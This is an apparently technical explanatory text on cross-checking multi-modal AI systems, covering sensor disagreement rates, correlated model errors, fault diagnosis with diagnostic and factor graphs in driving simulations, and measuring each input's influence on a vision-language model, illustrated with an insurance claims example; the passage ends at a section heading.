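Two correct conclusions can look incompatible if they refer to different moments. Suppose two cars approach each other at a combined speed of 50 metres per second. If the LiDAR scan is a tenth of a second older than the camera image, the oncoming car will be 5 metres closer in the image than in the scan. The program can correct for this using the time stamps and the car's estimated speed, as the racing car's software does with late readings.

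Sensors also cover different areas. A LiDAR unit on the roof may detect a motorcycle that a van hides from a lower camera. The check should compare only objects in areas that both sensors can observe, and record the rest as "not comparable". Staff should also track the share of objects that can be compared. If dirt on the camera reduces that share from 80% to 30%, the disagreement rate may stay the same even though the check covers less than half as many objects.

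Some information exists in only one modality. A camera can detect whether a traffic light is red, while LiDAR can only measure the light's position and shape. In the claims pipeline, a photo may show a scratched bumper while the form lists €1,500 for a broken parking sensor behind it. Both can be correct, because the photo can't show the sensor. The insurer could set separate limits for parts that are usually hidden, but the photos still couldn't confirm those claims.

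When real errors are rare, innocent conflicts can easily outnumber them. If the check finds errors in 5 of 1,000 claims and flags another 30 because of innocent conflicts, only one alarm in seven points to a real error. If the insurer removes 20 of the innocent conflicts by correcting for hidden parts, the share rises to one in three.

### What a low disagreement rate can hide

Suppose a camera model and a LiDAR model each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and c the share of cases in which both are wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong models give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one is wrong. The camera model alone is wrong in e₁ − c of the cases and the LiDAR model alone in e₂ − c. If there are no innocent conflicts, the disagreement rate is

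d = e₁ + e₂ − 2c

In the example below, the two models make independent errors in clear weather, so c is 5% × 8%, or 0.4%. Fog makes both models less accurate and causes them to miss the same obstacles.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model wrong (e₁) | 5% | 20% |
| LiDAR model wrong (e₂) | 8% | 20% |
| Both wrong (c) | 0.4% | 17% |
| Disagreement rate (d) | 12.2% | 6% |
| At least one model wrong | 12.6% | 23% |
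| Share of those cases that the check finds | 97% | 26% |

The disagreement rate falls by half while the error rates rise sharply, so a team that watched only the disagreement rate would conclude that the system had improved. If the errors had remained independent in fog, c would have been 4% and the disagreement rate would have risen to 32%.

A high disagreement rate proves that at least one model has a high error rate. Since d can't exceed e₁ + e₂, one of the models must be wrong at least d/2 of the time, which is 6.1% in clear weather. A low disagreement rate puts no upper limit on the error rates, because two models that always make the same mistakes never disagree. An unexpected fall in the rate is therefore also worth an alarm, although it may be a real improvement.

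To estimate c, staff have to check some cases in which the models agree, because the shared errors all occur there. Many teams would naturally label only the conflicts and so miss these errors.

With more than two possible answers, two wrong models can still disagree. If s is the share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer, the formula becomes d = e₁ + e₂ − c − s. A check on damage scores or repair costs is therefore more likely to find double errors than a yes-or-no check, unless the errors push both values in the same direction.

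### How often errors coincide

Software engineers were dealing with the size of c long before neural networks were common. Some safety systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

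In a million tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in about 127 tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistake independently. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from different universities shared failures, so contact between classmates can't explain them all. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small application. Supporters of the multi-version method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

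Two systems can make errors on the same items even if they share nothing but their inputs. Suppose 90% of items are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 41%. A model's overall error rate is then 5%. If two such models err independently on each item, both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, of all items. That is almost seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall error rates.

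Recent language models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the gap must arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both models in a pipeline may therefore reduce their errors but cause a comparison to miss a larger share of those that remain.

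*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

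All these systems received the same input, whereas a camera and a radar unit measure different physical signals, so their errors should coincide less often. This is the main reason to compare modalities and not just two models of the same kind. But sensors can still share a clock, a power supply, a mounting or a set of training labels. The insurer would lose some of the benefit if it used the same vision-language model to read the photo and the form separately. It would lose more if the model read them together, since it might resolve a conflict between them without reporting it.

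### News photos with the wrong caption

Checking whether a photo matches its text is also a way to detect misinformation. *NepOOC-M* (2026) defines an out-of-context post as a real photo with a caption that places it in the wrong context. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), such posts are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

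A simple check uses a model such as CLIP, which turns images and texts into embeddings of the same length and gives matching pairs similar ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If embeddings had only two numbers, a photo at (0.6, 0.8) and a caption at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96. The same photo and a caption at (1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.6.

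These scores have no fixed meaning. Matching pairs might average 0.30 with one model and 0.80 with another, and short captions may score differently from long ones. A team therefore has to calibrate the score on pairs that people have labelled as matching or mismatched, preferably from its own data, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

Suppose matching pairs score 0.30 on average and mismatched pairs 0.22, both with a standard deviation of 0.04. Flagging pairs that score below 0.26 then catches 84% of the mismatched pairs, but also flags 16% of the matching ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts are mismatched, the check flags 84 of them along with about 1,570 matching posts, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct. Calibration shows the team how weak the evidence from such an alarm is, but it can't separate pairs whose scores overlap.

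*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) compared ten detection methods on three benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of four of them and, for comparison, of a program that labels every post misleading.

| Method | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | XFacta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using CLIP embeddings | 80.2% | 60.7% | 65.7% |
| Classifier with CLIP embeddings and retrieved evidence | 89.4% | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| TRUST-VL, a specialised vision-language model | 90.1% | 74.0% | 83.4% |
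| SAFE-MR | 91.5% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| Always answering "misleading" | 50.0% | 66.2% | 50.0% |

A program created the mismatches in NewsCLIPpings by combining photos and captions from news archives. VERITE contains real cases, on which the classifier that used only CLIP embeddings did worse than always answering "misleading". People who spread false captions usually choose a photo that fits the story. Ni gives the example of a 2018 aerial photo of a flood in Japan with a caption about a 2025 flood in another city. The photo and caption are both about flooding, so their similarity is high, and the photo doesn't reveal the place or year.

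SAFE-MR therefore splits a post into separate claims and searches for outside evidence, such as an earlier publication of the same photo. It treats copies of one report as a single source. On a mixed set of 600 posts from the three benchmarks, its accuracy was 84.6% with this evidence and 64.3% without it. Without the evidence, its lead over a simpler classifier also shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 0.8. Its advantage comes mostly from outside evidence, and it is hardly better than the classifier at judging whether photo and caption fit together.

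SAFE-MR also estimates whether the evidence is sufficient and can decline to answer. In a test that included posts with missing or misleading evidence, Ni had it answer only the 80% of cases in which it was most certain, which would leave the other 20% for someone to examine. It was wrong in 8.5% of the cases it answered, compared with 13.8% when Ni used the classifier's own confidence to choose the cases.

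Benchmark scores can also be high for the wrong reason. *NepOOC-M* reports that the text alone is often enough to classify the posts in its benchmark, largely because of how the benchmark was built. A team can test for this by removing the photos or swapping them at random. If accuracy hardly changes, the detector isn't comparing the two modalities.

The insurer faces the same limit when a customer sends a real photo of someone else's dented door. The damage score fits the repair cost, so the consistency check passes. To find the fraud, the insurer needs evidence from outside the claim, such as an earlier claim with the same photo or a registration record showing that the customer's car is a different colour.

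## Finding the faulty component from several test results

When the photos suggest a repair of €400 and the form lists €6,000, this single comparison shows the insurer that something is wrong, but not whether to inspect the image model or the text reader. Several overlapping comparisons can often identify the faulty component, because the tests that involve it tend to fail while the healthy components still agree with each other. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) turns this idea into a general method and tries it on the software of a simulated self-driving car.

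### Faults, tests and the syndrome

The method begins with a list of possible faults, such as "the camera model has missed an obstacle". Each test covers some of these faults and either passes or fails. A diagnostic graph links each test to the faults it covers. The syndrome is the list of all test results at one moment, and diagnosis means inferring which faults caused it.

Suppose a customer claims €600.00 and the text reader loses the decimal point and passes on €60,000. The damage score corresponds to a bill of about €500. The fusion step corrects the error and recommends paying €600. The insurer compares each pair of sums, and a test fails if one sum is more than twice the other.

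| Test | Sums compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image model and text reader | €500 and €60,000 | Fail |
| Text reader and fusion step | €60,000 and €600 | Fail |
| Image model and fusion step | €500 and €600 | Pass |

Both failed tests use the text reader, and the only test without it passes, so the text reader is probably the faulty component. A check on the final payment would have missed this masked fault.

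A diagnostic graph can also contain background knowledge, for example that a component must be faulty if its output is wrong. Antonante and colleagues list components and outputs separately. Driving software has to stop using a wrong output immediately, while designers and regulators want to know which component produced it. Most tests compare outputs, so the method has to infer which components are faulty.

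### Reliable and unreliable tests

The method allows for tests of different reliability. Three kinds follow fixed rules:

| State of the items a test covers | OR test | Weak-OR test | Weaker-OR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None faulty | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Some faulty, but not all | Fail | Fail | Pass or fail |
| All faulty | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

An OR test is ideal but hard to build. Comparing two detectors gives at best a Weak-OR test, because the test passes if both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

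Many practical tests are only Weaker-OR tests. One test in the car experiment compares the number of obstacles that two sensors report in the area they both cover. If the LiDAR model is correct but the camera model misses a pedestrian and reports a car that isn't there, the counts match and the test passes.

Under all these rules, a failed test proves that at least one item it covers is faulty. A passed OR test proves that every item it covers is healthy. A passed Weak-OR test proves only that the items are either all healthy or all faulty, and a passed Weaker-OR test proves nothing.

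### From two detectors to four

A system is k-diagnosable if its test results always identify all the faults correctly, provided there are no more than k of them. Two detectors with one comparison between them are 0-diagnosable, because a conflict doesn't show which of them is wrong.

When the camera and LiDAR models disagree, a test that covers only one of them can help show which is faulty. *VALISENS* (2025) describes a monitor that classifies a camera's condition, trained partly on physically produced faults. In its testbed, an object detector's quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. If the camera fails such a check while the two models disagree, the camera is the most likely cause.

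A third detector also helps. The table shows the results of comparing camera, LiDAR and radar in pairs with Weak-OR tests.

| Faulty detectors | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| LiDAR | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and LiDAR | Pass or fail | Fail | Fail |

Each single fault produces a different pattern of test results, so the system is 1-diagnosable. But if the camera and LiDAR models both miss a deer, their mutual test may pass, and the results look the same as if only the radar had failed. A program that assumes a single fault would then identify the radar as faulty, even though it was the only detector that found the deer. Even perfect OR tests wouldn't show which two detectors were faulty, because all three tests fail whenever any two detectors are faulty.

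Weak-OR tests that each compare two items can guarantee finding k faults only if there are at least 2k + 1 items and at least k tests cover each item. With three or four detectors, the tests can therefore guarantee finding only one fault. Finding two requires at least five detectors, and the way the tests connect them must meet a further condition.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) also compares outputs from consecutive moments, since an obstacle can't jump across the road between two measurements. For four outputs, this raised k from one to two. But the count treats a detector's outputs at two moments as separate items, so a detector that is wrong both times counts as two faults, the most that k allows.

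The researchers also corrupted a simulated car's GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. Their monitor compared the GPS, a motion sensor and the fused estimate of the car's position. It detected every disturbance, but the GPS error had spread to the fused estimate, so two of the three outputs were wrong. The monitor never identified both wrong outputs using tests from a single moment, but it did 46% of the time using tests from two consecutive moments.

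The insurer's fusion step has the same weakness when used to check the text reader against the image model, because its output depends on both of theirs. If it had accepted the €60,000 figure, its output would have matched the text reader's, and the image model would have looked faulty.

### The smallest set of faults

Often several combinations of faults fit the same results. Suppose the insurer had run only the two tests that failed. Five combinations would explain them:

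- the text reader alone
- the image model and the fusion step
- the text reader and the image model
- the text reader and the fusion step
- all three

One way to choose is to look for the smallest set of faults that fits. Let fᵢ be 1 if item i is faulty and 0 if it is healthy. For Weaker-OR tests, the program solves

minimise Σ fᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢ ≥ 1 over the items covered by each failed test

Here the answer is the text reader alone. This rule is sensible if faults are rare and independent, because one fault is then much more likely than two. It works poorly when a common cause, such as blurred uploads, makes several components fail.

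There isn't always a single smallest set of faulty components that explains the results. If only the comparison between the image model and the text reader fails, a fault in either one explains the failure equally well. Larger sets can also be reasonable candidates. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) gives the example of an alarm system in which the results fit one faulty component or either of two pairs that don't include it. Removing a component from either pair would leave some result unexplained, so a cautious engineer would consider both pairs too.

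The search can become very slow in large systems, since no known method is fast in every case. Each search took Antonante and colleagues about 3 milliseconds because their graphs were small.

When several explanations remain, a further test may separate them. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated spacecraft that photographs an asteroid. A program predicts what a set of image checks would show under each of three faults: a rapidly changing scene, a damaged lens, or too few visible features. It then turns the spacecraft towards a view in which these predictions differ most, while limiting how far it strays from its planned course. All the methods compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the one that chose its own movements identified the mild faults. The method assumes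 there is only one fault at a time. An insurer could apply the same idea by asking the customer for a second photo from an angle that would show whether the first was misleading.

### Weighing explanations by probability

Real tests also raise false alarms, and some components fail more often than others. The probabilistic version of the method takes both into account. It multiplies the probability of each combination of faults before the tests by the probability of the test results under that combination:

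P(faults given results) = (1/Z) · P(faults) · Πₖ P(result of test k given the faults it covers)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A factor graph represents this product, with one factor for each test and each piece of background knowledge. The program searches for the most probable combination. Since 16 possible faults already have 65,536 combinations, Antonante and colleagues use an approximation called belief propagation, which repeatedly updates the estimates for neighbouring parts of the graph.

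For the tests, they suggest a model called Noisy-OR. If dᵢ is the probability that a test detects fault i, and aᵢ is the probability of a false alarm about it, the chance of a pass is

P(pass) = Πᵢ (1 − dᵢ) for faults that are present × Πᵢ (1 − aᵢ) for faults that are absent

Suppose the camera, LiDAR and radar models are each independently faulty 5% of the time. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.01, a test between two of them fails about 2% of the time if both are healthy, 90% if one is faulty and 99% if both are faulty. The test between the camera and LiDAR passes, and both tests involving the radar fail.

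| Explanation | Probability before the tests | Probability of these results | Product | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone is faulty | 4.5% | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 79% | 3.58% | 97.4% |
| No fault, two false alarms | 85.7% | 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Camera and LiDAR are faulty | 0.24% | 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.8% | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| The other five combinations | 9.5% | Varies | 0.06% | 1.6% |

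The radar seems almost certain to be at fault, but Noisy-OR assumes that a test is more likely to fail when both detectors are faulty than when only one is. If both detectors miss the same deer, the test is less likely to fail than if only one does.

Suppose the camera and LiDAR models share a gap in their training data. Each is still wrong 5% of the time, but they are wrong together 3% of the time instead of 0.25%, and when both are wrong, their outputs match 80% of the time. The probability that the radar alone is faulty then drops to 65%, and the probability that the camera and LiDAR are both faulty rises to 32%. The test results haven't changed, so the diagnosis depends heavily on what the team assumes about shared errors. The method can use probability tables other than Noisy-OR, but the team needs enough recorded double faults to fill them in.

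### The Apollo experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored the part that finds obstacles, which has separate camera, LiDAR and radar detectors and a fusion step. Each of the four outputs could contain three faults: a missed or invented obstacle, a position more than 2.5 metres off, or a wrong class, such as "car" for a bicycle. Each of the four components could also have one fault of its own, making 16 possible faults in total.

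The 18 tests compared every pair of outputs for each kind of output fault. The researchers ran them every 0.3 seconds in ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. Of the resulting 1,650 samples, they used 1,320 for training and 165 for the final evaluation. The simulator supplied the correct answers.

Two simple rules serve as baselines for the factor graph and the search for the smallest set. One marks everything that a failed test covers as faulty. The other marks only the less reliable side of a failed test, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then the fusion step, LiDAR and camera. The identification columns show the share of possible faults that each method correctly marked as present or absent. The last column shows how often each method correctly decided whether anything was wrong.

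| Method | Identification, all 16 faults | Output faults | Component faults | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blaming everything covered | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph identified faults best overall, but it beat the ranking by less than one percentage point, and the ranking did better on component faults. The ranking also takes almost no work to set up. However, it would fail whenever the supposedly reliable component is the faulty one, and the same order may not suit another car or climate.

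The high accuracy figures partly reflect how rare the faults were. For outputs, the factor graph had an accuracy of 96.7%, a precision of 85% and a recall of 67%, which together imply 146 real faults among 1,980 entries (165 samples with 12 possible output faults each). The factor graph found 98 of these faults and reported 17 that weren't there. A monitor that always reported "no fault" would have been 92.6% accurate, more than the rule that blames everything.

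The factor graph also scored poorly on detection. The simple rules report a fault as soon as any test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm. But the 76.7% is an average of 88.5% for outputs and 64.9% for components. On outputs alone, the factor graph was behind the simple rules by one of the 165 samples. A team could use a simple rule to detect a fault and the factor graph to locate it.

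Adding tests between consecutive moments raised the factor graph's overall accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%, while the accuracy of the search for the smallest set fell from 91.1% to 89.3%. In theory, combining moments can't reduce the number of faults a system is guaranteed to identify, but this holds only if the tests follow the assumed rules. Differences this small could also come from using a different set of samples.

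How many faults the method could guarantee to identify depended on the kind of test:

| Assumption about the 18 tests | Faults guaranteed to be identifiable |
|---|---|
| OR | 5 |
| Weak-OR | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | 0 |

A missed obstacle counts as two faults, one in the output and one in the component that produced it, so five faults allow for at most two faulty components. Three faults, as in the small example with three detectors, allow for only one. The search for the smallest set used the Weaker-OR assumption, so no such guarantee applies to its 91.1%.

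The researchers also derived a bound on the average number of mistakes that holds for any kind of test. With N possible faults, m test samples and a confidence of 1 − δ, the true average is at most

observed average + N · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per sample. For 16 faults, 165 samples and 95% confidence, the formula adds 1.7, so the true average should be below 2.8. The bound assumes independent samples, but two moments 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are usually very similar.

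### A deer on the road

In another scenario, which was not in the training data, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera model didn't, so the test comparing the two failed. The deer was still outside the LiDAR's field of view. The factor graph correctly identified the camera's mistake 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds, so the warning came early enough. The camera-radar test alone could not have shown which of the two was wrong, so the factor graph presumably also used the probabilities learned in training and the comparisons with the fused output.

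As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. The camera and LiDAR models both missed it, so their outputs matched and no test failed. For a few metres, the monitor reported no fault while the car was heading for the deer. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again.

Antonante and colleagues suggest a better test that accounts for an obstacle being unlikely to vanish just because it leaves one sensor's view. Keeping an alarm active for a few seconds would also bridge such a gap. In ten further runs with different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

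The monitor in the 2020 study did raise false alarms. Antonante and colleagues placed an overturned truck in the car's lane, and Apollo hit it in 14 of 20 runs. The monitor would have prevented nearly all of these collisions. In rain, however, about 8% of its most serious alarms came when no crash was imminent, because Apollo sometimes misidentified wet road as an obstacle.

A self-driving car doesn't need to brake for every fault it identifies, because failing to detect a car behind a barrier is less dangerous than failing to detect a pedestrian ahead. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore adds a step after identification that generates plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much riskier the planned path is in them than in the scene the car perceived.

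### Tests on vehicles and robots

Diagnoses are harder to evaluate on real machines than in simulation, where the true fault is known. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the true cause of a real failure, so it creates simulated failures with known causes to score diagnoses against. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that most tools for creating such faults in cars cover one kind of sensor, or at most camera and LiDAR. It provides a toolkit that covers camera, radar and LiDAR.

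*ACT* (2026) tests a small wheeled robot with two bump sensors and a display. The paper's table of results works like a list of syndromes. If the robot reacts to a bump on the right but not to one on the left, the left sensor is faulty. One row is ambiguous, because a blank display can mean that the display is broken or that both sensors are.

*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of a diagnosis system on 31,500 groups of readings with artificial faults. The system issued a diagnosis for 77.3% of them, and 92.1% of these diagnoses were correct, so it correctly diagnosed about 71% of the faults. When the sensor had a constant offset, 96.4% of the diagnoses were correct, but only 63.1% were correct when the sensor multiplied every value by a wrong factor. The system also diagnosed a fault in 6.7% of healthy groups. If one group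 in 100 were faulty, only about one diagnosis in ten would concern a real fault.

The faulty sensor doesn't always give the most abnormal readings. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding the faulty sensor on a simulated four-legged robot with 37 sensor faults. Choosing the sensor with the most abnormal readings was right for only 8 of them, presumably because one bad sensor can disturb the whole gait, which changes the readings of healthy sensors too.

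The researchers' own method correctly identified 27 of the 37 faults. It uses a simple model that predicts the robot's movements and shows how much each sensor contributes to them. When a movement is abnormal, the method selects the sensor that pushed it furthest in the abnormal direction. The researchers had chosen ten of the faults partly on the basis of the method's early results, but it also identified 19 of the other 27. On two other simulated robots, it identified only 6 of 13 faults on one and 8 of 13 on the other.

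Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by replacing or correcting the suspected sensor's readings and letting the robot try again. The number of successful walks rose from 259 to 429 out of 640, close to the 451 reached when they always corrected the sensor that was actually faulty. These diagnoses used recordings of earlier faulty runs. When the method had to find the fault during the walk, 382 attempts succeeded.

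*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic diagnosis on a physical robot that had to find a person, greet them and present a car. In all eight runs, the diagnosis matched human observers' judgment of whether the task had succeeded. Three runs failed or only partly succeeded, and the diagnosis matched the observers' judgment of the cause in two of them. These are too few runs to estimate its accuracy.

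In six of ten failed runs in the study's simulations, the components on both sides of the breakdown reported success, so a list of faulty components would miss the fault. For example, the navigation component stopped once the robot reached the right place, but the greeting component also needed the robot to face the person. In a separate test of this step, eight of ten attempts failed before the developers added a requirement about direction. A similar failure occurred on the physical robot. Neither component had violated its own requirements, so a diagnostic graph must also list the boundary between them as a possible fault.

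One way to find the faulty component is to write down what each component assumes about its input and guarantees about its output. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies this to a driverless car with perception, planning and tracking components. The tracker guarantees that the car enters an intersection only when it is its turn, but assumes that the road isn't icy. If the car enters too early on a dry road even though the planner told it to wait, the tracker is at fault. On an icy road, the tracker's guarantee doesn't apply. In the study's example, this reasoning traces the fault to the perception component, which had failed to detect the other cars.

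## Conflicting inputs inside a single multi-modal model

In the claims pipeline, the photo yields a damage score and the form yields a sum of money, so a program can compare the two. If the insurer replaced the image model, the text reader and the fusion step with one vision-language model, that model would take the photo and the form together and return a single recommendation. If the photo showed a scratched bumper and the form reported a total loss (a repair would cost more than the car is worth), the model might recommend paying €12,000. That answer would not show that the photo alone pointed to about €400.

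The model may well have registered the scratch, even though someone reading its answer sees only the input that prevailed. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested vision-language models on images that contradict what a language model would expect. The models' activations clearly contained the visual information even when their answers followed the expectation. The strength of this encoding hardly predicted whether the answer would follow the image (a correlation of 0.20), but the gap between the two competing signals in the last layer predicted it well (0.85). *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for video, where visual information overrides sounds that the model has represented internally.

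### Recovering a comparison

The most direct way to expose the conflict is a modality removal test, which runs the model again with one input left out. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked models each question with the image only, with a text only, and with both. For the disputed claim, the results might look like this:

| Input | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Photo and form | Total loss, pay €12,000 |
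| Photo only | Minor damage, pay €400 |
| Form only | Total loss, pay €12,000 |

The single-input answers disagree, and the joint answer follows the form. To summarise many such cases, Deng and colleagues take only the items on which the single-input answers differ and calculate a text preference ratio:

TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

Here p_text and p_image are the shares of these items on which the joint answer matches the text-only and image-only answers, respectively. Suppose the form and the photo produce different single-input answers for 60 claims in a month. If the joint answer matches the form's answer in 42 claims, the photo's in 12 and neither in 6, the ratio is 42/(42 + 12), or 78%.

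The test needs two extra model calls per claim, which could almost triple the cost. The insurer might therefore run it on every claim above €2,000 and on a random 5% of the rest. These tests are enough to estimate which input has more influence on the model's output, but they will miss most conflicts in smaller claims.

A claim without a photo may also be unlike the model's usual inputs, in which case the answer may be a guess. Deng and colleagues asked three models questions about an image but replaced the image with an unrelated passage, and the models still answered 19% to 35% of the questions correctly. The form-only answer is therefore not always based only on the form.

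Replacing the photo avoids the gap, but a random photo from another claim may show a different car and create a new conflict. A photo of a badly wrecked car of the same type and colour would be a better substitute. If the model recommends €12,000 with either photo, the photo isn't affecting the decision. Staff should also rerun some claims unchanged to measure the normal variation between runs.

A method that needs no extra call is to have the model describe what the photo shows and what the form claims before it makes a recommendation. This adds only a few lines of output. But the model has both inputs available while it writes each description, so one input can affect the description of the other. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, a model told to describe the sound of a clip described the man and the table in the picture. The insurer's model might likewise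 report severe damage in the photo because the form mentions a total loss. Generating each description in a separate call with only that input prevents this, but takes about as much compute as the removal test.

The driving system in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* deliberately keeps the readings separate. Its perception components report structured facts, and a program weights them by reliability, flags ambiguous attributes and records which source supplied what before a language model reasons about the scene.

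The insurer could also keep its old image model running beside the new system, since a small model costs little to run. A damage score of 10 next to a recommendation of €12,000 is an obvious conflict. But the old model also needs monitoring, and its score doesn't show how the new model interpreted the photo.

### Measuring each input's contribution

Removal tests can also show how much each input affects the answer. Let v be the probability that the model assigns to "total loss". If the model doesn't report probabilities, the insurer can estimate v by running it several times and counting how often it answers "total loss". The table compares the disputed claim with one in which the car really is a wreck.

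| Input | Disputed claim | Real wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Photo only | 1% | 94% |
| Form only | 95% | 95% |
| Both | 85% | 97% |

For the real wreck, removing the photo lowers the probability by 2 points and removing the form lowers it by 3. Both inputs look unimportant, although either would have been enough without the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, corrects for this. It averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With two inputs,

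φ_photo = ½ [v(photo) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(form)]

and the formula for the form is the same with the two inputs exchanged. For the real wreck, the photo contributes ½(94 − 5) + ½(97 − 95) = 45.5 points and the form 46.5. For the disputed claim, the photo contributes ½(1 − 5) + ½(85 − 95) = −7 points and the form ½(95 − 5) + ½(85 − 1) = 87. In each case, the contributions add up to the difference between using both inputs and using neither.

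The run with neither input can be shared across all claims, so two inputs require two extra calls per claim. Three inputs require six and four require fourteen, because the method uses a run for every combination. To get a monthly figure, the insurer should average the absolute values of the contributions, since a photo raises the probability in some claims and lowers it in others. The result measures only influence, so even a photo of the wrong car can have a large contribution.

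### Fusion drift

A model can start to combine its inputs differently while still processing each one as well as before. This fusion drift changes how much photos and forms each contribute to the model's output, but it doesn't show up when accuracy is tested on each input separately.

The order of the inputs can change which one a model follows, even when the model itself stays the same. Deng and colleagues found that one model relied more on the text when the text came before the image. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an image, a sound clip and a text that each named a different thing, such as a different animal. In one version, the image was a picture of a written sentence and the sound was a spoken one. Gemma 4's answer followed the image 76% of the time when the image came first, 17% when it came second and 46% when it came last. Qwen2.5-Omni showed nearly the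 reverse, following the image 12% of the time when it came first and 44% when it came last. An engineer who reordered the insurer's prompt while tidying it could change which input the model follows without noticing.

A changed contribution can also be a sensible response to changed inputs. In the table below, an engineer reorders the prompt in one month, and in another the insurer introduces a form that includes the garage's estimate.

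| | Normal month | Prompt reordered | New form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the photo alone | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Correct from the form alone | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Photo's share of the contributions, live claims | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Photo's share, stored reference claims | 45% | 15% | 45% |

As with other stored reference items, a shift on these claims suggests a change in the model, the prompt or the settings. The new form lowers the share only on live claims, where the form has become more informative. The accuracy of the form alone won't always rise in such cases, so the insurer needs the stored claims.

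Some of the stored claims should contain conflicts between the photo and the form. If the two lead to the same decision on 98% of live claims, a model that begins to ignore the photo entirely can lose only about 2 points of accuracy. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* recommends deliberately mismatched tests because naturally matching sound and pictures can hide a model's bias toward one input.

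### Finding a conflict when asked

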